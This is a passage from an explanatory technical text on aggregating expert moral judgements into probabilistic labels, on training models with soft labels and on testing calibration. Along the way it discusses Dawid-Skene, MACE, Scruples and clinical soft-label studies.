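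Most of that near-certainty comes from multiplying four matching votes. Even if the fifth expert were as reliable as the others, the label would still be 0.9986. Discounting her vote matters more in close cases. If her four colleagues split evenly, her "impermissible" would lower the label from 0.50 to 0.36, whereas the same vote from someone with a 90 per cent rate would lower it to 0.10.

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, designed their model for crowd workers who choose bad labels to maximise their pay. MACE assumes that a worker either gives the true answer, with probability θ, or ignores the item and picks from a personal habit, such as always clicking the same box:

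$$P(y=k \mid z) = \theta\,\mathbf{1}[z=k] + (1-\theta)\,P(\text{habit}=k)$$

The fifth expert's rates fit this formula exactly if θ is 0.4 and her habit is to choose "impermissible" five times out of six. MACE would therefore model her as ignoring 60 per cent of the cases, even though she has a firm moral principle.

### When discounting a dissenter is justified

Discounting some judges' answers is justified when the question has a right answer that the judges are trying to report and their errors are mostly independent. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested this in a simulation with known answers and twelve annotators, two of whom were adversarial. With five labels per item, the Dawid–Skene model recovered 94.4 per cent of the right answers, compared with 87.3 per cent for majority voting. When mediocre annotators replaced the adversarial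 ones, the model's lead shrank to 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

Moral datasets contain some errors of this kind too. An expert may tick the wrong box, misread "impermissible" or answer at random after a long shift. These mistakes should be scattered across cases, and the expert would probably correct them if asked again. But the fifth expert disagrees with the majority only about life support, would give the same answers next week, and can explain her reasons. If we call her answers errors, we assume that the majority is right about ending life support, which is the question in dispute.

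If moral questions have true answers, as moral realists hold, the fifth expert may be wrong, but the model has no evidence about moral truth beyond the votes. Four colleagues who trained in the same department may share a mistake, which the model would count as four independent confirmations. A builder can use the model to check data quality, by reading the cases where it marks someone as unreliable, without using its output as the label.

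Hidden-answer models are also used in weak supervision, where programmers write rough rules to label large amounts of data instead of having people label it. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017) describes a procedure in which each rule votes for an answer or abstains, a model estimates how accurate the rules are, and the resulting probabilities are used to train a discriminative model. For hospital cases, one rule might mark treatment as impermissible whenever the notes contain "refuses" and "has capacity".

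Engineers also call these outputs probabilistic labels, but a 0.9 here reflects confidence in a set of rules and may not match any person's credence. Rules often overlap, and Bach and colleagues warn that ignoring this leads to misjudging the rules' accuracy. Their method for automatically detecting overlaps raised F1 by an average of 1.5 points in existing text-extraction systems.

### Hidden answers in moral data

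*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the hidden-answer idea to graded moral scores. The judges were language models, which scored 42,501 dilemmas from a Reddit forum for acceptability under each of five moral theories, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method estimates each judge's typical score for acceptable conduct and for unacceptable conduct, and how much those scores vary, instead of the judge's error rates.

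To compare the hidden-answer method with a plain average, the team added a fake judge that gave 0 or 1 at random. Under plain averaging, the fake judge agreed with the combined verdict more than any real judge did, presumably because the real judges' scores were mostly moderate and its extreme scores had more influence on the average. The fake judge barely affected the hidden-answer method. The test shows a weakness of plain averages that an expert who gives only 0 or 1 could also exploit. It doesn't show that the method can distinguish a random judge from a principled dissenter, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that what makes one moral consensus better than another remains an open question.

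In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) applied a hidden-answer model to more than 250,000 annotations by nearly 700 people. The annotators had marked which moral foundations a text expresses: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. They did not judge whether anyone acted rightly.

| Dataset | Texts | Annotators | Annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 33,686 | 23 trained | 128,454 |
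| News extracts | 54,867 | 654 crowd workers | 73,001 |
| Reddit comments | 17,885 | 6 trained | 61,226 |

Skorski and Landowska used a Dawid–Skene model with weak prior assumptions. For a yes-or-no question, each annotator starts with an expected accuracy of 80 per cent, and this assumption carries only as much weight as two and a half real answers. They then added each language model as another annotator and compared its estimated error rates with those of the human annotators.

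Earlier comparisons used simpler rules to decide the right answers. Language models outperformed people on strict majority labels, but that rule kept mainly the less ambiguous texts. The models missed more moral content than expected under an inclusive rule, which counts a foundation as present if even one annotator marked it. With probabilistic labels, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) missed 19.4 per cent of the moral content on average, compared with 52.7 per cent for people, and raised false alarms in 16.1 per cent of the remaining cases, compared with 10.1 per cent for people. They typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators, but only between the 14th and 57th percentiles when judging whether a tweet or comment had any moral content.

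The labels may not explain the whole change, since these were separate studies. The language models also helped determine the answers they were tested against. The news extracts had only 1.3 human annotations each on average, so a language model's answer was often one of just two. An independent expert reviewed a selection of texts in which the models had found much more moral content than people had, and sided with the models on most of them. This suggests that people really had missed some of it, but a coder with a narrow idea of fairness would also appear to miss moral content.

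### Which labels train better models

Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Aggregating soft labels from crowd annotations improves uncertainty estimation under distribution shift*, compared seven ways of turning votes into probabilistic labels. Distribution shift means that test data differ systematically from training data, as when a hospital uses a model trained on another hospital's cases. The seven were vote shares, a softmax of the vote counts, two averages that weight people by their agreement with the majority, and three hidden-answer models (Dawid–Skene, MACE and GLAD). GLAD also estimates how difficult each item is. They also tested an eighth method, which averaged the labels from the other seven.

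The probability produced by the softmax method depends on the number of voters. A vote of four to one gives 0.95, while a vote of eight to two, with the same vote share, gives 0.998.

Deciding whether online comments are toxic was the closest of the four tasks to moral judgement. The training labels came from annotators chosen for their identity groups, and the test labels came from a general pool. In the results below, a higher F1 is better, and the penalty measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the test labels.

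| Training label | F1 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 68.3 | 0.459 |
| Vote share | 68.9 | 0.613 |
| Dawid–Skene | 71.1 | 0.472 |
| MACE | 64.0 | 0.467 |
| GLAD | 60.6 | 0.468 |
| Average of all seven | 68.1 | 0.440 |

Only the average of the seven methods had a lower penalty than the majority label on all four tasks. Wright and Augenstein advise against methods based on annotators' skill for subjective tasks because MACE and GLAD had poor F1. However, the Dawid–Skene model, which also estimates each annotator's error rates, had the best F1, so skill estimates alone can't explain the poor F1 of MACE and GLAD.

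The toxicity test that gave vote shares, the simplest probabilistic label, a poor penalty used majority labels, which favour a model that ignores disagreement. When Wright and Augenstein instead compared the models' probabilities with the general pool's vote shares, training on vote shares was among the better methods, while Dawid–Skene and MACE gave badly wrong probabilities for more comments. This second comparison is more relevant to a label meant to describe a panel's opinion.

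An earlier paper, *Scaling and Disagreements* (Uma, Almanea and Poesio, 2022), also found that the best label depends on the data. MACE's probabilities worked best for a dataset of mixed quality, while plain vote shares worked best for judging whether texts are misogynistic, where annotators' backgrounds shape their answers. All these studies started from hard labels, so none tested averages of credences.

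### Scaling answers by agreement

*Capturing expert uncertainty* (Mitchinson, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) started from experts' graded answers about earthquakes near a volcano in New Zealand. The study received 89 completed questionnaires, each covering ten of 80 earthquakes. For each earthquake, the experts rated four possible types on a slider from −1 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). The study contains no moral data and did not train a model, so it can only suggest a technique.

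The team averaged the scores for each type, multiplied the average by a measure of how well the experts agreed about that type across the ten earthquakes, and applied softmax with a temperature of 0.3. In one batch, agreement was 0.90 for earthquakes caused by breaking rock but only 0.19 for a "hybrid" type, so an average score of 0.5 would shrink to 0.45 for the first type and to about 0.10 for the second. No earthquake in the study received a probability above 0.5 of being a hybrid, even though five of the twelve experts were completely certain that one of them was.

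A moral panel should be wary of copying this method. With three possible answers, the scaling could lower the probability of "optional" merely because experts disagree about when it applies. With two, it counts disagreement twice, because the dissenter has already lowered the average before the scaling moves the label towards 0.5. The temperature also matters. If the credences in Case B run from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, their mean is 0.6, and a temperature of 0.3 turns this into a label of 0.98 before any scaling for agreement. Mitchinson and colleagues chose 0.3 because a temperature of 1 made their four-way labels too even, which doesn't justify using 0.3 for two answers.

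### Keeping the answers separate

The builder can also keep the answers separate and train a model with one output for each expert. The hospital can then combine the predictions or look at them side by side. For a case like Case B, the hospital could learn that four experts would probably approve and one would strongly object. This method needs many answers from every expert. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) compares it with a less demanding method, which groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group. On a panel of five, the dissenter might be the only member of their group.

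Separate models can also show which judgements a majority label would remove. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled how different demographic groups judge whether content is safe, and found that most groups considered some content unsafe even though the majority had labelled it safe. Someone still has to decide whose judgement counts. The system in *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) can give priority to Asian annotators when it screens for anti-Asian hate speech, and the paper calls such priorities a normative choice. Keeping the answers separate lets a hospital make that choice openly and change it later.

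Even a builder who trains on a single average should keep the original answers. For *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), a panel scored software products from 1 to 10, but the researchers kept only combined scores and could no longer calculate how well the panel had agreed. Besides the record of what the label means, a builder who wants to rebuild a moral label under a different rule needs:

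- each expert's original answers, under a code that stays the same across cases
- the exact text of the case that the expert saw
- any reasons she gave, and her answers to repeated cases
- the rule that produced the current label, with its weights, caps and temperature

Replacing experts' names with codes gives them limited protection on a small panel, because colleagues may guess who always objects to ending life support. The builder should therefore tell the experts in advance who will see their individual answers, and publish only the combined labels unless the experts agree to release more.

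## Training a model on probabilistic labels

Plain averaging gave labels of 0.55 for Case A and 0.80 for Case B. A training program has to adjust the model until its outputs for such cases are close to these labels. The usual loss, cross-entropy, needs no change because its formula works for a label of 0.55 as well as for a label of 1.

### How a label moves the output

Let *p* be the probability that the label gives to "permissible", and *q* the model's output. With two possible answers, cross-entropy is

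$$L(p,q) = -p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

A hard label of 1 removes the second term and leaves −ln *q*, which keeps falling as *q* approaches 1. With a label of 0.55, both terms remain, and an output near 1 makes the second term very large.

The sigmoid turns the model's raw score *z* into *q*, so the training program needs the slope of the loss with respect to *z*. It gets this by multiplying two simpler slopes:

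$$\frac{dL}{dq} = \frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}, \qquad \frac{dq}{dz} = q(1-q)$$

The factor *q*(1 − *q*) cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{dL}{dz} = q - p$$

The program moves the score in the opposite direction to the slope, by *p* − *q* times a constant called the learning rate. Suppose the model currently gives 0.7 for Case A. The last column below uses a learning rate of 1, far larger than those used in practice, to make the change visible.

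| Label for Case A | *p* | Push on the score | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1 | +0.30 | 0.76 |
| Vote share | 0.8 | +0.10 | 0.72 |
| Mean credence | 0.55 | −0.15 | 0.67 |

Training on the majority label raises the output, while training on the mean credence lowers it, although both labels come from the same five experts. In a real model, training changes the network's weights rather than the score directly, so each step also shifts the outputs for other cases, mostly similar ones.

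With three or more answers, the slope for each score is again the output minus the label, and training pushes the score in the opposite direction. If a classifier gives an action 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08 for "positive", "discretionary" and "negative", and the label is 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, the pushes are −0.17, +0.15 and +0.02.

### Where training settles

The push disappears when the output equals the label, and the loss is lowest at that point. For Case A, the loss at several outputs is:

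| Output | Majority label (1) | Vote share (0.8) | Mean credence (0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.64 | **0.69** |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | **0.50** | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | **0.01** | 0.93 | 2.08 |

The lowest loss in the last column is still 0.69. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, explain this by splitting cross-entropy into two parts:

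$$L(p,q) = H(p) + D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

*H*(*p*) is the entropy of the label, which training cannot change. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the output is from the label and is 0 only when they match. A model with a loss of 0.69 on Case A may therefore match the label exactly. Its loss can be compared with that of a model trained on majority labels only if both are scored against the same labels.

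Singh and colleagues also argue that the order of *p* and *q* matters. They say that for a label of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the reversed divergence would be lowest if the model gave the first answer a probability of 1. This is wrong, because the reversed divergence is 0.51 at that output and 0 when the output matches the label. The order only matters when the model can't match the label exactly.

A model usually has to give nearly the same output to many similar cases. If it can't tell *n* cases apart, their slopes add up to

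$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (q - p_i)$$

which is 0 when *q* is the average of their labels. The builder's choice of label therefore decides where the output settles:

| Training label | Cases like A | Cases like B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | near 1 | near 1 |
| Vote share | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean credence | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The first row gives "near 1" because a sigmoid reaches 1 only at an infinite score. The gradient shrinks as the output rises but never changes sign, so the output keeps rising slowly until training stops. Only training on the mean credence makes the model treat the two cases differently.

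Singh and colleagues compared majority labels with vote shares on datasets for three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating the politeness of texts, and recognising what hard photographs show. They used a large pretrained model to turn each text or picture into numbers, kept that model fixed, and trained a small network on those numbers, repeating the final training ten times.

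| Task | People per item | Accuracy, majority label | Accuracy, vote share | KL, majority label | KL, vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Photographs | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Training on vote shares brought the models' outputs closer to people's answers on every task, and accuracy either stayed about the same or improved. The paper reports an average reduction in KL divergence of 32 per cent, but the figures in its own table give reductions of 13, 16 and 32 per cent, an average of about 20. Some reduction was also to be expected, because only one model in each pair had trained on the kind of label used in the test. The result for politeness, the closest of the three tasks to moral judgement, suggests that about seven votes per item are enough for some benefit,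 although none of the datasets contains credences.

### Training on individual votes

A builder can skip the averaging and enter each expert's vote as a separate training example. At an output of 0.7, the four yes votes in Case A each push the score up by 0.3, and the single no vote pushes it down by 0.7. The average push is (4 × 0.3 − 0.7)/5 = +0.1, the same as the push from the vote share of 0.8. Training on individual votes therefore has the same target as training on vote shares, but the score fluctuates more during training. The same holds for credences, since the five credences in Case A give an average push of −0.15 whether they are entered separately or as one mean.

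Training on a single person's label at each step, instead of the average, adds noise but doesn't seem to do much harm. Collins and colleagues tried this in one version of their picture experiment and measured the models' cross-entropy against held-out vote shares. Models trained on people's percentages scored 1.28 with individual labels and 1.37 with averaged labels. Models trained on votes scored 1.29 with individual labels and 1.33 with averaged ones. Individual labels did slightly better in both comparisons, but the differences are within the margins of error.

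Separate entries for each vote are a problem when some cases have many more votes than others, because a case with 100 votes has twenty times as much influence on the model as a case with five. This can't happen if the same five experts judge every case.

### How hard labels can give moderate outputs

A model trained on hard labels can still give intermediate outputs. If similar cases have different labels, the model's outputs for those cases will be close to the average of the labels.

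Suppose a hospital has hundreds of confidentiality cases that a model can't tell apart, and a new panel of five experts votes on each. The credences follow the bell curve described earlier, with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 69 per cent of all experts would vote "permissible". If the votes are independent, about 82 per cent of the panels will have a majority for "permissible". The output then depends on what the builder does with the answers:

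| Training label | Output for these cases |
|---|---|
| Majority of five votes | 0.82 |
| One expert's vote per case | 0.69 |
| Vote share of five | 0.69 |
| Mean credence of five | 0.55 |

In this example, a model trained on majority labels ends up further from the mean credence than one trained on single votes from randomly chosen experts, even though each majority label takes five times as many votes to produce. Majority voting removes much of the variation between labels on similar cases, and a model trained on yes-or-no labels can learn uncertainty only from that variation. Discarding scenarios with low agreement, as ETHICS did, removes still more of it, leaving few similar cases with opposite labels.

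The averaging also depends on the model not memorising its training data. A large network may find some detail that distinguishes every case, such as the patient's age, and learn to give 0.99 to the cases labelled "permissible" and 0.01 to the others. A new case then gets an output near 0 or 1, depending on which training case it resembles. Singh and colleagues saw signs of this when the loss on held-out data began to rise earlier for models trained on majority labels than for models trained on vote shares. Stopping training early limits the problem.

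There is also a mathematical reason to expect soft labels to help most with close cases. *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* (2024) calculates how many neurons are enough to guarantee a low error rate. When the classes are hard to separate, the number for soft labels is roughly the number for hard labels multiplied by the margin between the classes. With a margin of 0.01, the guarantee for soft labels therefore takes about a hundredth as many neurons. Smaller networks might also work with either kind of label, so the real advantage could be quite different. Pavlovic and colleagues similarly found that soft labels improved accuracy more on a collection of ambiguous handwritten digits than on ordinary ones.

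### Label smoothing

Machine-learning engineers often soften labels without asking anyone how sure they are. Label smoothing mixes each hard label with an even spread over all *K* answers:

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With two possible answers and a typical *ε* of 0.1, a majority label of 1 becomes 0.95. Case A and Case B have the same majority label, so both get 0.95. Raising *ε* to 0.9 would lower Case A to 0.55, but it would lower Case B to 0.55 as well.

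Label smoothing gives the score a finite target, so the output stops rising towards 1. This often makes a network perform better on new data, but the amount of softening carries no information about the case.

Some versions of label smoothing also use knowledge of the subject. *Scale-Aware Transformers for Diagnosing Melanocytic Lesions*, which classifies skin biopsies into four diagnoses, illustrates ordinary smoothing by giving 0.9 to the recorded diagnosis and 0.033 to each of the others. (The formula above would give 0.925 and 0.025, because it spreads the 0.1 across all four diagnoses, including the recorded one.) The paper also describes a constrained version, in which a slice of tissue that shows none of the suspicious region that led to the diagnosis can only be labelled with one of the less severe diagnoses. A moral dataset could use a similar rule, such as giving "required" no probability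 when a competent patient refuses the treatment, but that rule would express the builder's moral opinion rather than the experts' doubt.

Human uncertainty appears to contain information that artificial softening lacks. Collins and colleagues trained image classifiers on 900 pictures and scored them against the vote shares for 3,000 others. Hard labels gave a cross-entropy of 2.03, where lower is better. Two kinds of artificially softened label, random and uniform, reduced it to 1.77 and 1.60. Labels based on people's votes reduced it to 1.33, and those based on the percentages people gave reduced it to 1.37.

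Artificial labels can also look better than they are if the test uses them too. The ambiguous digits that Pavlovic and colleagues studied originally came with computer-generated soft labels. When tested against those labels on images that people disagree about, models trained on them seemed about 28 per cent more accurate than models trained on human answers. When the team tested the same models against human answers, accuracy dropped by 23 to 32 per cent for the models trained on computer-generated labels and rose for those trained on human answers.

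### Two meanings of an output of 0.5

A model trained on vote shares might give a new case 0.5 because it has seen many similar cases on which experts split evenly. Or it may have seen nothing similar, so the 0.5 carries no information about how experts would vote. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), in *SCRUPLES*, describe the two extremes as certainty that half of people would choose an answer, and a 50% chance that everyone would. A hospital should treat these situations differently, since the first calls for moral discussion and the second for more training data or a decision by a person.

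A sigmoid or softmax can't express the difference because it returns only one number per answer. Lourie and colleagues replace it with a Dirichlet-multinomial layer, which predicts a whole range of possible vote shares and how likely each one is. The layer takes the exponential of each score, as softmax does, but doesn't divide by the sum:

$$\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$$

With two answers, α₁ and α₂ define a bell-shaped, flat or U-shaped curve over all vote shares from 0 to 1. Its mean is α₁/(α₁ + α₂), the same number that softmax would give. The total α₁ + α₂ sets the width of the curve. With a mean of *m* and a total of *T*, the standard deviation is

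$$\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{T+1}}$$

If both alphas are 50, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the model predicts that experts will split nearly evenly. If both are 0.1, the mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.46 and most of the probability lies near 0 and 1. The model then predicts that experts will largely agree, but not which answer they will agree on.

For training, the builder supplies the number of votes for each answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the curve gives to those votes. For *k* yes votes out of *n*, this probability is

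$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\,\frac{B(k+\alpha_1,\; n-k+\alpha_2)}{B(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)}$$

where *B* is the beta function, which mathematicians use to normalise such curves. The next table applies the formula to a panel of five and three predictions with the same mean.

| α₁ and α₂ | Mean | Standard deviation | Loss if the vote is 4–1 | Loss if the vote is 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 2.06 | 2.88 |
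| 8 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 1.11 | 3.91 |
| 80 and 20 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 4.87 |

A high total lowers the loss when the panel votes as predicted and raises it when the panel votes the other way. Training therefore increases the total for kinds of case where the votes consistently match the prediction, and reduces it where they don't. With only one vote per case, the formula reduces to the ordinary softmax probability, which doesn't depend on the total, so the model can learn the total only if at least some cases have several votes.

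The layer also has limits that matter for moral labels. It learns only from vote counts, so it can't distinguish Case A from Case B. A builder who has credences could enter their sums as fractional votes (2.75 to 2.25 for Case A and 4 to 1 for Case B), which would at least give the right means. The loss also doesn't force the total to be low for texts quite unlike the training data, because training never scores the model on them. A high total is therefore weak evidence that the training data covered an unusual case well.

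### The Scruples experiment

Lourie and colleagues tested the layer on Scruples, a collection of moral judgements that they built for the purpose in 2020. Their study was an early attempt to train models on the full range of people's moral opinions, and it remains one of the few that directly compare types of training label on moral data.

Its main part has 32,766 anecdotes from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, with 626,714 judgements from comments posted between November 2018 and April 2019. In each judgement, the commenter blames the author, the other person, everybody or nobody, or asks for more information. A program extracted the judgements, using only direct replies to the post so that the opinions would be more independent. The median anecdote has eight judgements, but some have thousands more.

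The second part has 10,000 dilemmas, each a pair of short descriptions of actions taken from the anecdotes' titles. For each pair, at least five crowd workers chose the action they thought was less ethical. In one pair, all five thought it was worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

The team trained two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, in four ways: with the majority label, the vote share, the vote counts (which treat each vote as a separate example) and the Dirichlet-multinomial layer. The results below are for RoBERTa, the better model. Cross-entropy compares its predictions with the vote shares (lower is better), and F1 compares them with the majority label (higher is better).

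| Training method | Anecdotes, cross-entropy | Anecdotes, F1 | Dilemmas, cross-entropy | Dilemmas, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1.043 | 0.278 | 0.578 | 0.757 |
| Vote share | 1.027 | 0.346 | 0.570 | 0.764 |
| Vote counts | 1.045 | 0.239 | 0.570 | 0.763 |
| Dirichlet-multinomial | 1.027 | 0.296 | 0.570 | 0.760 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.735 | 0.682 | 0.495 | 0.848 |

The last row estimates how well a perfect model would do. Such a model would output the exact share of the whole community that holds each opinion, but it still couldn't predict which members happen to comment. Lourie and colleagues estimated its score by working out which community-wide shares were plausible given each item's votes and the pattern across the dataset, then averaging the loss over them. In simulations where they knew the true cross-entropy, their estimate was within about 1 per cent of it.

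Training on plain vote shares did as well as using the more elaborate layer on cross-entropy, and better on F1. The improvement over majority labels therefore came from using all the votes, not from the layer. Training on vote counts did no better than training on majority labels for the anecdotes, probably because the few stories with thousands of votes dominated training. For the dilemmas, where every item has the same number of votes, training on counts is equivalent to training on shares.

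Because the two methods are equivalent, the difference between their scores gives a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. For BERT, they scored 0.598 and 0.594 on the dilemmas, a difference of 0.004 that can only come from chance and tuning. The gain from using vote shares instead of majority labels was 0.010 for BERT and 0.008 for RoBERTa. This gain is small but probably real, since it appears with both models and on both datasets.

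Switching from majority labels to vote shares closed only about 5 per cent of the gap to the best possible score on the anecdotes and 10 per cent on the dilemmas. Most of the remaining error on the anecdotes seems to have come from the models' poor comprehension of long stories. Both models are small by today's standards, and one with better comprehension might gain either more or less from soft labels.

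The comparison may also understate the benefit. Before scoring, Lourie and colleagues adjusted each model's overall confidence with a temperature. This makes an overconfident model less confident, which corrects part of the error that majority labels cause. But the same temperature applies to every case, so it can't make the model less certain about Case A than about Case B.

### When the experts' numbers are noisy

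Scruples contains votes but no credences. The best evidence on models trained on one expert's own probabilities comes from medicine. Nguyen, Valizadegan and Hauskrecht proposed giving the training program an expert's probability alongside her yes-or-no label in *Learning classification with auxiliary probabilistic information* (2011). They tested the idea on patients at risk of a dangerous immune reaction to heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, in *Learning classification models with soft-label information* (2014). Nguyen gives the full results in *Efficient Learning with Soft Label Information and Multiple Annotators* (2014).

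Three clinical pharmacists each reviewed the records of the same 377 patient situations, drawn from a database of heart-surgery patients. For each one, they rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the evidence pointed to a risk of the reaction. They also said whether they agreed or disagreed with an alert for that patient, and whether they did so strongly or weakly. Agreement or disagreement served as the yes-or-no label that the models had to predict.

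The simplest method fitted a linear model directly to the ratings, divided by 100. It minimised the squared difference between output and rating, which, like cross-entropy, is lowest at the average label. A variant first converted the ratings to log-odds and performed about the same. (With several experts' credences for one case, that variant would settle at their log-odds average instead of the plain one.)

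Nguyen's main proposal uses only the order of the ratings. If a pharmacist rates one patient 60 and another 40, the model should give the first patient a higher score, but it doesn't matter by how much. Nguyen writes this as a condition for every pair of patients in which *i* has the higher rating:

$$f(x_i) - f(x_j) \ge 1 - \xi_{ij}, \qquad \xi_{ij} \ge 0$$

Here *f* is the model's score, and *ξ* is the amount by which the gap between a pair's scores falls short of 1. Training minimises the sum of these shortfalls, together with a similar penalty for patients on the wrong side of the yes-or-no boundary and a penalty for large weights. Two constants set how much the order counts relative to the yes-or-no labels. The program chooses them by testing on held-back data, so it can reduce the influence of the ratings if they are unreliable.

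With 250 patients, there are 31,125 pairs. To save time, Nguyen also tried sorting the patients into five groups by rating and requiring each patient's score to fall on the correct side of the four boundaries between groups. This method needs only 1,000 conditions and usually gave similar results.

The next table shows how well the models ranked new patients, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. The measure is the percentage chance that a model gives a higher score to a patient for whom the pharmacist agreed with the alert than to one for whom she disagreed, so guessing would give 50.

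| Pharmacist | Training examples | Yes-or-no labels only | Fitting the ratings | Ranking by ratings | Ranking by the four answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 68.9 | 60.0 | 75.9 | 78.7 |
| First | 250 | 78.3 | 70.1 | 80.8 | 80.7 |
| Second | 40 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 67.7 | 73.8 |
| Second | 250 | 81.1 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.9 |
| Third | 40 | 70.3 | 53.7 | 71.8 | 76.5 |
| Third | 250 | 79.0 | 58.6 | 80.8 | 81.9 |

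Fitting the ratings directly mostly did worse than using yes-or-no labels. The main exception was the second pharmacist, for whom it did better at four of the five training sizes up to 120 examples. Ranking did better than yes-or-no labels in every row, and its advantage was greatest with few examples. That matters for ethics panels, which may never judge more than a few dozen cases. *Learning with Confidence* similarly reports that, in a simulation, soft labels helped especially with small samples and when one answer was rare.

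Nguyen blames inconsistent ratings for the failure of direct fitting. The third pharmacist's ratings barely distinguished patients for whom she agreed with the alert from those for whom she disagreed, averaging 48 and 39, compared with 59 and 28 for the second pharmacist. In separate tests on five public datasets, Nguyen added artificial noise to accurate probabilities. Direct fitting did well when the noise was weak, but when it was strong, direct fitting could do worse than yes-or-no labels, while ranking still did better than them.

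Another explanation is that the two questions meant different things. Pharmacists rated how strongly the evidence pointed to a risk, while the yes-or-no label recorded whether they agreed with an alert. A pharmacist might well agree with an alert at a 40 per cent risk, because missing the reaction could kill the patient. A model fitted to the ratings learns to predict ratings, but the test scored it against the yes-or-no labels. This would also help explain why the four answers worked better than the ratings, since the yes-or-no label came directly from those answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model trained on credences is bad at predicting credences.

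Ranking produces a score that isn't a probability, which is a drawback for moral labels. The score can place Case B above Case A, but it can't show that B is at 0.80 and A at 0.55. The test measured only order, so it couldn't detect this drawback. A builder who needs probabilities would have to convert the scores afterwards, using cases whose credences are reliable.

For most moral datasets, cross-entropy on the mean credence is the better starting point. Random errors in the credences partly cancel out when the builder averages over five experts, and again when the model averages over similar cases. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, so if every expert avoids the ends of the scale, the model will learn to avoid them too.

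If the form asked for both credences and verdicts, a builder can check for problems before training by comparing the two for each expert. An expert's numbers probably aren't precise enough to fit directly if the two questions clearly mean the same thing but her average credence is almost the same for actions she calls permissible and actions she calls impermissible, as with the third pharmacist's ratings. Ranking can still use the order of those numbers.

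## Testing whether the model's probabilities can be trusted

Suppose a model trained on mean credences gives 0.6 for a new confidentiality case. Before a hospital relies on that number, someone should check whether experts who read the case would also average about 0.6. The most common calibration test can't show this, and it favours the wrong models when experts are unsure.

### Why the usual calibration test misleads

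Weather forecasters check calibration by counting. If a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about 60 of them. Expected calibration error (ECE) applies the same idea to a classifier. The tester groups the test cases into bands by the probability of the model's preferred answer, such as 0.5 to 0.6. In each band *b*, the tester compares the model's average confidence with the share of cases in which its preferred answer was correct. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each band:

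$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share correct}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\bigr|$$

In moral cases, an answer usually counts as correct if it matches the majority label. Suppose there are 100 test cases, and in each one the experts' mean credence in "permissible" is 0.6 and the majority label is "permissible". One model gives 0.6 for every case. All its outputs fall in one band, and "permissible" is correct every time, so its ECE is |1 − 0.6| = 0.4. A second model gives 1.0 for every case and has an ECE of 0, even though it leaves out the experts' uncertainty. If the models are compared with the experts' mean credences instead, the first has an error of 0 and the second has an error of 0.4.

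The rain test works because it rains on some of the 100 days and not on others. In the moral example all 100 outcomes are the same, because each majority label leaves out the experts' doubt. ECE against majority labels is still useful to a hospital that wants to predict how its ethics committee would vote, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned how sure the experts are.

Testing against vote shares can mislead too. Case A has a vote share of 0.8 and a mean credence of 0.55, so a model that gives exactly the mean credence looks wrong by 0.25. The test has to use the same quantity as the training label:

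| Training label | Compare the output on new cases with | A good result means that the model can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Majority labels | which answer would win a vote |
| Vote share | Vote shares | how the experts would split |
| Mean credence | Mean credences | how sure the experts would be on average |

### Measures that use the experts' probabilities

Several measures compare the model's output *q* with the experts' probability *p*, and each of them overlooks something.

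- KL divergence, the part of cross-entropy that training can reduce, grows without limit as the model approaches certainty on a case where experts have doubts. A few extreme outputs can therefore dominate the average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares *p* and *q* with their midpoint and never exceeds 1. Raising the output for Case B from 0.99 to 0.9999 triples the KL divergence, from 0.43 to 1.34, but increases the Jensen–Shannon divergence only from 0.08 to 0.11.
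- The Brier score works with the experts' probability in place of an outcome, as the squared difference (*q* − *p*)². It treats an error of 0.05 the same everywhere, although the difference between 0.94 and 0.99 may matter more than the difference between 0.50 and 0.55.
- ECE can use the average of the experts' probabilities in each band instead of the share correct. Errors in opposite directions within a band then cancel out.
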